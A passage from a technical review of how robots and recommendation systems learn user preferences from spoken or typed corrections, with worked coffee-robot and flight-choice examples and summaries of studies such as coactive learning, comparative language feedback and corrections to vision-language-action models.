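The combined learner used α = 0.5 for every remark. Its conclusions still lean towards whichever reading fits the words better, as in the worked example, but it can't learn that a particular customer usually uses words to point out a flight and seldom to describe a preference. Lin and colleagues suggest letting the balance depend on the remark or on what the learner knows about the person. They also note that a booking site could let customers click on the flight they want. This would prevent the learner from misreading which flight the customer meant, which reduces its accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether a customer who said "JetBlue" prefers that airline or was only identifying the flight.

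The same confusion could arise with the coffee robot. Someone who wants the cup kept away from the laptop might say "take the route by the window" because that is the easiest way to name the longer route. If distance to the window is one of the robot's features, a learner that treats the remark as a description will infer that this person prefers coffee to be carried near windows.

### Commands turned into goals

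Lin and colleagues present their action-only learner as representative of earlier systems, which used words to find behaviour and then inferred the reward from the behaviour. In an early example, *Translating English to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014) used demonstrations of what to do when given a command to learn the meanings of individual words as reward functions. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to robots. Other systems at the time translated a command into a sequence of steps, which often suited only one situation. A reward function specifies what the robot should achieve and leaves the steps open, so the robot could carry out commands in new environments, and a second robot with different actions could use what the first had learned.

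In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-designed rewards with a neural network that takes in a command and the robot's view of a room and returns a score. They trained it by inverse reinforcement learning on ten demonstrations per task in simulated houses, with commands such as "go to the fruit bowl". An agent that planned with the learned reward succeeded 36.4% of the time in new houses. A network of almost the same design, given the same commands and views but trained to copy the best actions, succeeded 8.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that copying is harder to learn across many houses because the command names only the goal, so the network has to work out the route for each layout.

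The 36.4% success rate depends on a planner with a complete map of the house. When Fu and colleagues had the agent learn by trial and error from the same reward, it succeeded in 8.0% of tasks in new houses, or 14.9% with extra hints that they had to compute from the map. So the rewards carried over to new houses better than the copied actions did, but an agent that couldn't plan well got little benefit from them.

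These systems learned goals, which contain less information than preferences. "Go to the fruit bowl" is finished when the robot gets there, and it doesn't show how the person weighs speed against breakages on the way. Fu and colleagues also generated their commands from a fixed grammar. A command could be unclear about which object it meant, for instance in a house with two beds, but not about whether it expressed a one-time choice or a lasting preference.

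When remarks are vaguer, it seems to help to use them as more than an extra input to the network. Hwang and colleagues used a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop to compare the method from Fu's group with *Masked IRL*, in which the words determine which features the reward may depend on. *Masked IRL* was clearly better on the preferences it had trained on. On new preferences, it did best when a language model first used the demonstration to complete remarks as bare as "Table". About 76% of the completed remarks were correct.

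### Flight choices and current language models

Most of the recent work on flight recommendation has kept customers' choices and dropped their remarks. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, gave small language models up to 25 earlier interactions with each user and had them predict the next choice. The untrained models were right 40% to 42% of the time, not far above chance for three flights. The researchers then had the models write hypotheses about what each user liked, with a confidence score for each, and trained the models with these. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 76%. Nearly all of the gain came from the training. Models trained on the raw history of choices reached 62% to 74%, while models given the hypotheses without training reached only 42% to 48%. The content of the training signal also matters. On a similar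 flight task, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, got better recommendations from a model trained to imitate a Bayesian learner than from one trained on the users' true choices.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the FlightPref setting so that the model sees five rounds of a user's choices and may then ask multiple-choice questions before it recommends a flight. For each possible question, the model estimates how much the answer would improve its recommendation, and it asks only if the improvement exceeds a fixed penalty for taking the user's time. With GPT-4.1, the average reward of the recommended flight rose from 0.17 without questions to 0.36 with about 1.5 questions per user. Asking every user four questions also gave 0.36. This suggests that past choices leave a few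 important preferences unclear, and that a learner can often identify them and ask about them.

Peng and colleagues did use the customers' words. They took 20 sets of hidden weights from FlightPref with the accompanying remarks, and turned each choice among three flights into two pairwise comparisons. GPT-4 read each remark and marked which of the eight features mattered, but not whether the customer wanted more or less of them. The learner got the direction and size of the weights from the comparisons. It needed fewer comparisons to reach accurate weights than a learner that had only the comparisons. This method doesn't try to extract numerical weights from remarks that don't contain them, but it still treats every word as a sign of what the customer cares about. For "i like the flight that is $64", the obvious choice is to mark only price. The learner would then assume that stops and airlines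 played no part in this choice, although the customer may have mentioned the price only because it was the quickest way to identify the flight.

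## What does "farther from the stove" or "too slow" say about a weight?

GPT-4's marks on the flight remarks had no direction, but a comparative correction has one. Someone who says "farther from the stove" wants more distance, and someone who says "too slow" wants more speed, at least compared with the run they have just seen. The learner can write this as an inequality:

w·(Φ(τ′) − Φ(τ)) > 0

Here τ is the run the robot showed, and τ′ is an improved run of the kind the person asked for. The inequality means that τ′ must score higher than τ under the person's weights.

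Suppose the coffee robot takes route A (0.1 m from the laptop, 5 s) and a person says "farther from the laptop". If the learner treats route B (0.5 m, 8 s) as the improved run, then 0.4 w_d − 3 w_t > 0, so w_d must be more than 7.5 times w_t. On a graph of w_d against w_t, the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the learner discards every pair of weights on one side of it. Further corrections add more lines, and the weights that satisfy every correction form a wedge.

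But the person never mentioned route B. If τ′ is the same 5-second trip with 10 cm more clearance, the inequality is 0.1 w_d > 0, which only shows that the person likes clearance. If τ′ instead passes at 0.2 m and takes 5.5 s, the ratio must be above 5. The learner can tell from the person's words which feature should change and in which direction, but it has to guess the rest of the improved run.

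A correction also compares two runs that start from the same situation. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between any two runs, including runs with different starting points, can narrow down the possible weights further than corrections can. People make such comparisons when they say things like "this morning's trip was better". The proof concerns what the learner could know after receiving every possible comparison or every possible correction, so it doesn't show that a single comparison is more informative than a single correction.

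### Too slow at 1 m/s, too fast at 2

Suppose the robot carries the cup along a 10 m path at a constant speed of v metres per second. The trip takes 10/v seconds, and the risk of spilling grows with v². If w_t is how much the person minds each second and w_s is how much they mind the spilling risk, the cost of the trip is

cost = w_t × 10/v + w_s × v²

and the reward is minus the cost. Going faster lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, at −10 w_t/v² + 2 w_s v = 0, which gives

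v³ = 5 w_t/w_s

So the ratio w_t/w_s determines the person's ideal speed. The cost curve has a single lowest point, so every speed below the ideal is too slow and every speed above it is too fast. Three remarks then narrow the ratio as follows:

| Remark | What it implies about the ideal speed | Ratio w_t/w_s |
|---|---|---|
| "Too slow" at 1 m/s | Above 1 m/s | Above 0.2 |
| "Too fast" at 2 m/s | Below 2 m/s | Below 1.6 |
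| "Still too slow" at 1.5 m/s | Above 1.5 m/s | Above 0.675 |

"Too slow" and "too fast" don't conflict here because they describe different runs. Together the three remarks place the ratio between 0.675 and 1.6. A learner that recorded only "wants more speed" and "wants less speed" would have to treat them as a change in the person's preference.

If the reward were linear in speed alone, R = w × v, the corrections would conflict, because "too slow" would require a positive w and "too fast" a negative one. Whichever sign the learner picked, the robot would go as fast or as slowly as it could. For an intermediate speed to score highest, the reward needs two features that change in opposite directions as speed increases, such as trip time and v².

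*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) uses this kind of conflict to detect missing features. Its learner stores every pair of a suggestion and the user's improved version, and checks whether any set of weights satisfies all the inequalities at once. If none does, it concludes that a feature is missing and asks the user why the improved version is better. In the speed example, the check would fail after the second remark, and an answer such as "it spills when it rushes" would point to the missing feature. The check can't distinguish a missing feature from a user's mistake, so after one mistake the learner could ask for a reason after every later suggestion. Teso and colleagues recognise this problem but did not run into it in their experiments.

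### How far away is the improved run?

The limits of 0.2 and 1.6 assume that a person who says "too slow" means only that a slightly faster trip would be better. Many methods instead pick a specific improved run and compare the two. That changes the limits:

| Remark | Slightly different run | Run 0.5 m/s different | Run 1 m/s different |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too slow" at 1 m/s | Ratio above 0.2 | Above 0.375 | Above 0.6 |
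| "Too fast" at 2 m/s | Ratio below 1.6 | Below 1.05 | Below 0.6 |

In the last column, the learner imagines 2 m/s as the correction for 1 m/s, and 1 m/s as the correction for 2 m/s. No ratio satisfies both inequalities, even though the person has been consistent. Some ratios satisfy the inequalities in the middle column, but 1.37, the ratio of someone whose ideal speed is 1.9 m/s, does not. That person would truthfully call 2 m/s too fast but like 1.5 m/s even less.

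Small steps also have a drawback. The learner should treat the inequality as probable, not certain, because a hard cut based on one mistaken remark would rule out the true weights for good, but a small step then provides little evidence. Suppose the learner uses the exponential choice rule with β = 1 and w_s = 1, and hears "too slow" after a run at 1 m/s. If the improved run is at 1.1 m/s, the two runs score almost the same, so the remark is only 1.4 times as likely under a ratio of 1 as under a ratio of 0.1. If the improved run is at 2 m/s, the remark is about 12 times as likely. The large step therefore gives much stronger evidence, but for a boundary in the wrong place, while the small step puts the boundary in the right place. One fix is to drop the imagined run and model the remark directly, with a high probability of "too slow" whenever the ideal speed is above the one shown.

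### Learning from slight improvements

Researchers used such inequalities before anyone extracted them from speech. Shivaswamy and Joachims called the approach coactive learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). The system proposes something, the person returns a version that is better but not necessarily the best, and the system shifts its weights by the difference in features:

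w ← w + Φ(τ′) − Φ(τ)

Suppose the coffee robot starts with both weights at zero and drives at 1 m/s. The user, whose ideal speed is 1.75 m/s, changes this to 1.5. The faster trip takes 3.33 fewer seconds and raises v² by 1.25, so the reward weights become −3.33 on time and +1.25 on v². The positive weight is wrong because this user minds spills. The rule treats every change in the features as wanted, including changes the user only tolerated. The robot now drives at its top speed of 2 m/s. The user has to slow it to 1.75 three times before the weights reach −1.19 and −1.56, at which point the robot chooses 1.56 m/s.

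The rule works because its errors can't build up for long. Shivaswamy and Joachims give a short proof that limits the average gap between the score of the run shown and that of the best run. Below, w* denotes the person's true weights.

1. Each correction raises w*·w by exactly the amount by which the improved run beats the shown one in the person's eyes.
2. The shown run was the best one under the current weights, so the change in w never points in the direction w already has. If no feature list is longer than C, the length of w after T corrections is therefore at most 2C√T.
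3. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so all the improvements together add up to at most 2C√T × |w*|.
4. If each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best run, the average gap is at most 2C|w*| / (α√T).

Halving this bound takes four times as many corrections. Someone who closes only a tenth of the gap each time still teaches the robot eventually, but the bound is ten times as high. If the person sometimes makes the run worse, the bound gains an extra term that shrinks only if these mistakes become rarer.

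In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) applied the rule to two robots with two arms each. Instead of speaking, users clicked on a better trajectory in a ranked list, pushed the arm to a better position at one point on its path, or dragged that point on a screen. The features included pairs of object properties, such as a liquid moving near something electronic, so a correction about water near a laptop could also apply to soup near a phone.

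Jain and colleagues compared each method's top choice with expert ratings of 3,400 trajectories on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, their method's match score was 0.89 on supermarket checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, where 1 is a perfect match. A method that treated each correction as the best possible trajectory scored 0.45 and 0.54. Spoken corrections may not lead straight to the best trajectory either, since someone who gets 1.5 m/s after saying "faster" may still want 1.75.

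Five users trained the checkout robot on ten tasks of increasing difficulty. They averaged about three clicks, two pushes and 5.5 minutes per task, and relied more on pushes as the tasks got harder. The two users who trained the household robot already knew its simulator, so those results are weaker evidence about ordinary people.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) is a recent version of the same idea. It compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, and also compares stretches of the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in, because the timing of an intervention is also evidence. The same could apply to remarks. If the person was silent at 1.5 m/s and said "too fast" at 1.9 m/s, the learner can probably infer something about 1.5 m/s from the silence.

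### One bit or log₂(2k)

A coactive learner gets a complete improved run from its user. A comparative remark doesn't include a run, but it can still be more informative than a choice between two runs. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally probable beforehand. A choice between two runs has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. If a person can name any one of k features and ask for more or less of it, there are 2k possible remarks, so a remark can carry up to log₂(2k) bits. With five features that is 3.3 bits, one for the direction and 2.3 for the choice of feature.

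The learner gets this much information only if it assigns equal probability to all the remarks beforehand and a person with given weights would always make the same remark. Suppose there are five features, and the learner assigns 70% probability to "farther from the laptop" and splits the rest among the other nine remarks. Then the remark carries at most 1.8 bits, and less if people choose the topic partly at random. Comparisons also carry less information when the answer is predictable. For example, the learner gets almost nothing from a choice between a careful trip and one that knocks over the laptop.

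Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, got some of this extra information without using free-form language. They showed people two simulated car trips, asked which was better, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. With seven driving features, such as speed and distance to other cars, each query had 14 possible answers, so an answer could provide up to 3.8 bits of information.

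In their model, the probability that a person names a feature rises exponentially with its contribution to the difference in reward, which is the size of its weight times the difference in that feature between the routes. Routes A and B differ by 0.4 m and 3 s. With w_d = 10 and w_t = 1, distance contributes 4 points and time contributes 3, so at β = 1 the person mentions the distance to the laptop with probability 0.73. Under this model, the person may still care about the extra seconds without mentioning them, whereas the other method treated every unmentioned feature as irrelevant.

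With only these two features, though, the reason adds no information beyond the choice. Distance contributes more than time exactly when the person prefers B, so choosing B already implies the reason. The model treats the choice and the reason as separate observations, so it would raise the probability of w_d = 10 over w_d = 5 from 50% to 88%, when the choice alone supports 73%. The reason helps when several features favour the same trip and the learner can't tell which of them mattered.

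Basu and colleagues tested the method on ten students with at least a year of driving experience. Each student answered 20 queries of each kind, and the car then drove in ten new situations using the weights from each method. In 74% of cases, the students preferred the trip from the method that asked for reasons. That method asked two questions per query, so part of the gain came from extra work by the students. They didn't seem to mind, and rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness.

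People also compared the trips more reliably when they had to give a reason. In a pilot study, the estimate of β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 with reasons. If two trips differ by one point of reward, people with these values of β would choose the better one 83% of the time without reasons and more than 99% of the time with them. Basu and colleagues think this may be because their system picked pairs that differed in only a few features, to make the reasons useful, and such pairs are easier to compare.

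### A shared space for movements and words

Yang and colleagues replaced the feature menu with typed language. Their method first learns to place movements and remarks in the same space, so that a remark becomes a direction in which a movement can change. The training data consists of triples: two runs τ_A and τ_B, and a sentence u that describes how the second differs from the first, such as "move closer to the cube". The sentence doesn't have to match anyone's preferences. A network turns each run into a list of numbers z(τ), and a language model called T5 turns the sentence into a list ψ(u) of the same length. Training then raises

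sigmoid(ψ(u)·(z(τ_B) − z(τ_A)))

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value is high when the sentence points the same way as the change from the first run to the second. After training, the sentence pointed the right way for about 83% to 85% of held-out examples in two simulated settings.

When a person watches a run τ and says u, the learner adds the two lists. The sum z(τ) + ψ(u) stands for the improved run, which nobody has to plan or film. The robot might be unable to carry out such a run, for example one that keeps well clear of the stove but takes no longer. The learner then trains a reward function r on two kinds of preference. The explicit one is that the improved run beats the run shown:

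P = exp r(z(τ) + ψ(u)) / [exp r(z(τ) + ψ(u)) + exp r(z(τ))]

This has the same form as the exponential rule for choosing between routes A and B. The implicit preference comes from the choice of topic. A person who said "farther from the stove" could have said "faster" instead, so the learner assumes the change they asked for would improve the run more than the others. It samples other sentences from a list and applies the same formula, replacing the run shown with z(τ) + ψ(u′) for each unused sentence u′. Training minimises the sum of both errors.

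The reward function r must allow for nonlinearity in z. If r were a weighted sum of the numbers in z, then z(τ) would cancel out of the formula, leaving only w·ψ(u). "Too slow" would then provide the same evidence at 1 m/s as at 2 m/s, and "faster" followed by "slower" would be as contradictory as in a reward linear in speed. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, which can peak at a middle speed, but their method therefore learns a network instead of a short list of weights that a person could read.

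The preference implied by a correction depends on how much change each word is assumed to mean. Suppose "farther" means 10 cm more clearance and "faster" means one second less. Saying "farther" then implies that 0.1 w_d > w_t, so w_d/w_t is above 10. If "faster" meant half a second less, the ratio would only have to be above 5. People don't have such amounts in mind when they speak. They may also mention the stove because it is easier to describe, or because they have already complained about the speed.

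### Simulated speakers and ten real ones

To test the method in simulation, Yang and colleagues used speakers whose preferences were known weights on features such as height, speed and distance to an object. Each speaker compared the run it was shown with the best run available and multiplied the difference in each feature by that feature's weight. It then picked a feature to comment on, with a probability that rose exponentially with this product, and chose a sentence about that feature at random from a list that GPT-3.5 had helped to expand.

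When the coffee robot takes route A and the best route is B, distance contributes 10 × 0.4 = +4 and time contributes −1 × 3 = −3, so under this rule the speaker asks for more distance more than 99.9% of the time. The speaker almost never asks for a shorter trip, since the best route is longer. The rule also doesn't let the speaker say nothing. When the run shown is already the best one, every difference is zero and the speaker picks a feature at random, whereas a real person would probably say "that's fine".

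In simulations of one robot arm lifting a cube and another pushing a button, the method needed fewer remarks to approach the true reward than a comparison-based learner needed comparisons. The run with the highest learned reward also reached the top true score sooner, especially in the button task. Training on both kinds of preference worked better than training on either alone. However, the simulated speakers comment on whatever has the most room for improvement, as the implicit preference assumes, which gave this part of the method an advantage it might not have with people.

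Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 pieces of feedback with each method, and half the group started with comparisons. After every five pieces, they rated the recorded run that was best according to what the robot had learned. They also filled in a survey.

| | Language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
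| Found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Across the survey's attributes, average scores for the language method were 23.9% higher, and each query took 11.3% less time, including typing. People watched one run instead of two, but composing and typing a sentence must have taken up much of the time this saved. That may be why more people found comparisons convenient. The time per query also varied more with language, because some runs took people longer to think about.

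The gain in information could be larger. With three features (speed, distance to the pan and success with the spoon), a remark can carry up to 2.6 bits. Each language query also takes 11.3% less time than a comparison, so language can provide up to 2.9 times as much information per minute. In the overview *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık, one of the study's researchers, describes learning from language as almost twice as fast by the clock as learning from comparisons. Most of this speed-up would have to come from needing fewer queries.

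Over the whole session, people rated the learned runs significantly better with language (p < 0.05). But the ratings fell between the fifth and the tenth remark, which should not happen if the robot is steadily learning. Yang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the early average may have been too high by chance, since there were only ten people and their ratings varied widely, or that people may have been more lenient after watching only five runs. Neither explanation has been tested, and the ratings would also fall if the robot drew some wrong conclusions from the later remarks.

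The remarks in this study were also less free than they could have been. The instructions told participants to get the spoon while avoiding the pan, said they could adjust the speed, and gave "avoid the pan better" as an example. The system had trained on sentences about the same three things, and Yang and colleagues note that it can handle only feedback about objects in its training data. The results are therefore good evidence that comparative remarks work better than pairwise comparisons when people talk about features the robot knows. This agrees with the finding by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues that an agent learned a path faster from comments than from choices between two paths.

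### Choosing which run to show

In the spoon study, the robot showed runs at random. It could learn faster with active querying, which means showing the run whose feedback would narrow the weights most. If the ideal speed is known to be between 1 and 2 m/s, a trip at 1.5 m/s halves the range whether the person says "too slow" or "too fast". Five trips, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, leave a range of 3 cm/s. After a trip at 1.05 m/s, the person would almost certainly say "too slow", which rules out only 5 cm/s.

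Hirota, Yang and colleagues added active querying to the language method in a longer journal version of the study, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025). With it, people's subjective scores were 8.31% higher on average than with random runs, according to the project page, LIRA Lab's *Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. The journal abstract also reports the 23.9% and 11.3% gains over comparisons, but these figures are from the 2024 study, so they are not a second confirmation.

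An 8.31% gain is modest next to the one Bıyık reports for comparisons, where choosing the pair with the highest expected information was ten times as data-efficient as earlier ways of choosing pairs. The two figures measure different things, but language plausibly benefits less from careful selection. Although a badly chosen pair wastes the whole query, a person who watches a randomly chosen run can still bring up whatever bothers them most.

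A more accurate model of the user doesn't always lead to better questions. Basu and colleagues let simulated users answer "I don't know" when no feature stood out. In a test with one set of true weights, this raised the probability that the learner gave to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to at least 0.8. When the learner also predicted these answers and chose its questions accordingly, the probability fell to 0.23, about as low as when it didn't ask for reasons. They suspect that this kind of prediction works badly with their measure of a good question, which is how many sets of weights the answer is expected to rule out.

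### "A bit" and "much"

People often add an amount to a correction, as in "a bit faster" or "much too close". A plain "too slow" at 1 m/s puts the ratio w_t/w_s above 0.2 but sets no upper limit. "A bit too slow" sets both limits. If "a bit" means at most 25% faster, the ideal speed is no more than 1.25 m/s and the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.39. If "much too slow" means at least 50% faster, the ratio is above 0.675, again with no upper limit. A mild complaint can therefore narrow the range of possible weights more than a strong one.

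But a quarter and a half are guesses. Ten centimetres farther may be "a bit" when the cup passes half a metre from the laptop and a lot when it passes at 10 cm. The learner could start with a rough scale for each feature and adjust it to the speaker. If someone says "a bit faster", gets 10% more speed and says "a bit faster" again, they meant more than 10% the first time.

The amount can also describe how strongly the person feels. Suppose one person has w_t = w_s = 1 and another has both weights at 0.1. They have the same ideal speed, 1.71 m/s, but a trip at 1 m/s scores 2.2 points below the ideal for the first person and only 0.2 below for the second. Both could truthfully call the trip "much too slow" if they mean the speed, but only the first would if they mean how much it bothers them. A learner that mistakes strength of feeling for distance from the ideal speed would make the robot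 overshoot.

Comparison methods can record how strong a preference is. Bıyık describes a slider that people use to indicate how much more they like one run than another, along with a model of how people give such answers, and reports that this significantly increased the information in each answer. Related queries ask whether the person wants more or less of an attribute such as speed, which is a comparative correction posed as a question. Unlike a slider, however, a phrase such as "a bit" has no fixed endpoints.

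Yang and colleagues' shared space is poorly suited to degree words because training pulls the length of every ψ(u) towards 1. "A bit faster" and "much faster" should point in roughly the same direction, so the learner would infer almost the same improved run from both. A version that let the length vary could take a longer step for "much" if its training sentences described how much the two runs differed as well as how.

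## Does a spoken correction change one movement or the preferences behind it?

Methods for handling spoken corrections differ in how the robot responds at that moment, and even more in what it retains afterward. Most robots that accept such corrections use them to adjust the current movement and then discard them, because their designers usually wanted to fix a movement that was going wrong. A learner that turns "keep the cup away from the laptop" into an inequality on the reward weights still has that inequality the next day.

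### A cost map that lasts until the cup arrives

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, turned the sentence into an extra term for the robot's planner. The planner minimises a cost. One part of it pulls the arm towards its goal and another keeps it from colliding with things. With the coffee robot, the sentence would go through four steps:

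1. A neural network takes an overhead picture of the scene, the position of the gripper and the sentence. It assigns a cost to every spot in the picture. For an object to avoid, the cost is highest at the object and falls with distance.
2. The network also produces a mask that marks where these costs apply. For "keep away" the mask covers the whole picture, and the planner therefore treats the sentence as a constraint. A mask that covers only a path means that the sentence names a place to go, such as "go to the left of the bottle".
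3. The planner adds the new costs to the old ones and replans from wherever the arm is.
4. The constraint stays on a list until the task ends. A place to go lasts only until the gripper gets close to it, and then the planner returns to its original goal.

The next task starts with an empty list, so on Tuesday the robot goes past the laptop again.

The extra cost has the same form as a feature weight, but its size comes from the designers' scaling rather than from the person. Suppose the planner's cost is the trip time in seconds, minus k for every metre between the cup and the laptop. Before the remark, k is 0 and the robot takes the shorter route, A. The routes tie at k = 7.5, as they did for w_d. If the scaling makes k equal to 10, the robot takes the longer route. If it makes k equal to 5, the robot takes route A again, even though the network interpreted the sentence correctly.

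In simulation, the planner alone got stuck in 6.4% of problems. One sentence got it unstuck in 81% of these and a second raised that to 93%, so overall success rose from 94% to 99%. "Stay away" sentences worked 95% of the time, but sentences with "behind" worked only 20% of the time. Sharma and colleagues ran no user study, and they trained their network on pictures of only four objects. On a real arm, it followed sentences about four of ten new objects, including a fork but not a book, so it might have failed with a laptop. Current vision models recognise such objects easily, but the list is still empty at the start of every task.

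### Bending one path

In *LATTE*, Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022) edited the planned path without changing the planner's costs. Their network takes the sentence, pictures of the objects, and 40 points along the path, each with a position and a speed, and generates a new path point by point. They trained it on 70,000 synthetic examples, in which a hand-written formula pushed random paths towards or away from objects.

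Ten people compared the new paths with the old ones. When the sentences used words from the training data, they judged 66% of the new paths better and 8% worse. When people typed whatever they liked, 46% were better and 24% were worse. The sentence affects only the current run. The network stays the same, so the planner produces the old path next time.

*ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) separates understanding the sentence from changing the path. For each object in view, the system generates two features, more distance and less distance, and describes each with a few phrases such as "Stay away from laptop". A small language model turns the person's sentence and all the phrases into lists of numbers, and the system picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the sentence's. If it picks "Stay away from laptop", it moves every point of the path within a fixed radius of the laptop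 farther away. The radius was 0.3, so if the unit is the metre, the remark would change route A but not route B, which passes half a metre from the laptop.

On 65,261 examples from Bucker and colleagues' data set, ExTraCT changed the path in the right direction 89% of the time, compared with 73% for their network. The gap came from corrections about the distance to an object, where their network was right only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Fifteen people then compared the two in simulation and preferred ExTraCT after 85.5% of corrections. In a test with five people and a real robot arm, ExTraCT was right 98% of the time and their network 67%.

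Both systems had trouble with opposites. Yow and colleagues found that "stay further away from the Egyptian cat" and "stay closer to the Egyptian cat" scored 0.91 for similarity, where 1 means identical. Their own system, ExTraCT, once took "Stay further away from the pineapple" as a request to move closer. But they could see which phrase it had matched, and adding the missing phrases removed the errors. The system can also alert the user when its best match scores below 0.6. Maurya (2025), in *OVITA*, objects that ExTraCT depends on features its designers wrote by hand. Any learner that adjusts weights on a fixed list of features has the same limit.

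ExTraCT identifies a feature (distance to the laptop) and a direction (more), which is all the learner needs to turn a comparative correction into an inequality on w_d. However, it uses this information to change only one path.

### Words that change what a joystick does

A person can also keep steering the robot while correcting it in words. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) gave people a two-axis joystick to steer an arm that moves in six ways, and used language to set what the axes controlled. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the arm along a path suited to that task. If the book arrives crooked, the person says "tilt down a little bit" and the same stick now controls the tilt. Each correction goes on top of a stack, and the person presses a button to remove it when the problem is fixed.

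Twelve people each tried three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer by a small knob. They finished significantly more tasks when they could give corrections than when they used the same joystick method without them or let a robot work alone after one instruction. All three methods learned from the same 50 demonstrations, and the corrections took less than two hours of extra recording. The method with corrections needs very little data because the person still does much of the work. Some participants steered one axis at a time.

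A misunderstanding does little harm here because the arm's movement is the joystick input multiplied by a mapping that the person's words set. The arm doesn't move while the stick is at rest, so the person can notice a wrong mapping after a small push. The stack is empty again when the task ends.

### Commands the robot learns to give itself

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, wanted corrections to last. Their two-armed robot has two networks. The high-level one looks at the camera images and issues a short command every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge", and the low-level one turns the command into movements. "Keep the cup away from the laptop" would work like this:

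1. The person says "stop" (or, more politely, "pardon") and then the correction.
2. The correction replaces the high-level network's command, and the low-level network tries to carry it out. It can do so only if it has trained on something similar, so "move the cup to the left" would be a safer choice of words.
3. The robot saves the sentence with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption.
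4. Later, the researchers retrain the high-level network on the saved corrections. It learns to issue the same command by itself when the cameras show a similar scene.

The correction leaves the robot with a habit. It may keep the cup away when it sees one near a laptop, but it has no estimate of how many seconds the person would give up for a metre of clearance.

Shi and colleagues tested the robot on packing a bag, making trail mix and wiping a plate, with 20 trials per method for each task. The people giving spoken corrections had no background in computer science or robotics. Live corrections raised success at the various stages by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, with nobody speaking, the gains were 15 to 45 points, and the robot had begun to give itself instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before it tried a grasp again. The corrections took much less work to collect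 than the demonstrations. The bag task needed about 2,000 labelled pieces of correction, compared with 41,500 pieces of ordinary demonstration. However, the low-level network could still do only what the demonstrations contained.

The saved data contains images and sentences but doesn't record who spoke. This is harmless for "open the gripper wider". But Shi and colleagues also give "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" as something a user might say, and a network retrained on that remark could add extra M&M's to everyone's bag.

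### Corrections to vision-language-action models

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, single networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. These models accept any sentence, but evidence from 2026 suggests that correcting them by speech may be hard. In *LangForce* (2026), one such model succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks when trained without instructions, and 47.8% when trained with them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the images alone were enough to identify the task, so the model could do nearly as well without learning what the words meant.

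*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) gave publicly available models a specific correction after a failed attempt, such as "Lower the gripper further down before closing it". In a manual check of 50 failures, the corrections identified the cause in 44, and the robot could have carried out all of them. Yet the corrected models recovered from fewer failures than models that tried again without a correction. *RoboThink* (2026) found a model that moved the same way whether the feedback was right or the exact opposite, because it was reacting to the presence of extra text rather than its meaning.

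Adding a layer that interprets the words helps. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model works out the next step from remarks like "that's not trash" before a second model moves the arm. In *RoboThink*, an agent turns the feedback into a change of movement, which the arm follows and reverses when the feedback reverses. If the robot has started on the wrong task, the agent rewrites the instruction and has the arm retrace its movements before starting again. In a test where the instruction swapped two objects, this raised success from 52% to 88%.

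These corrections help with the job in progress. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) makes a correction last a little longer. A person watches a video of the failure and gives a sentence with a direction, a size and a time, which becomes a fixed shift in the model's movements each time it repeats that task. A task here means one instruction in one scene, so the shift would be wrong if somebody moved the laptop. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, but learns which wordings produce better behaviour than the original instruction.

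### Corrections saved as notes

Recent systems that retain corrections mostly store them as text, outside the network that controls the arm. In an early example, *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), a robot stored what it learned from corrections, including users' preferences, and retrieved it in later tasks.

Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, collected 224 corrections from 20 people who watched a simulated robot do 20 household tasks. A language model rewrote each correction as a more general note, so that "you hit the table while you were moving" became advice to stay a safe height above the table. It also merged similar notes and dropped any that conflicted with saved code that had worked. On five new tasks with a real arm, the robot succeeded 88% of the time, against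 60% for one that had the same corrections without the merging or the saved code. Both could receive further corrections during the tasks, and the first needed fewer. Merging helped because irrelevant notes hurt performance. In simulation, the robot poured a can successfully in every trial with merged notes and in 40% with unmerged ones.

Merging notes works well for learning how toaster doors open. It works badly for preferences, because one person may want the cup kept far from the laptop while another wants the coffee quickly, and neither note is a mistake. Code that carries the coffee past the keyboard would also count as having worked, so merging could discard the note about the laptop.

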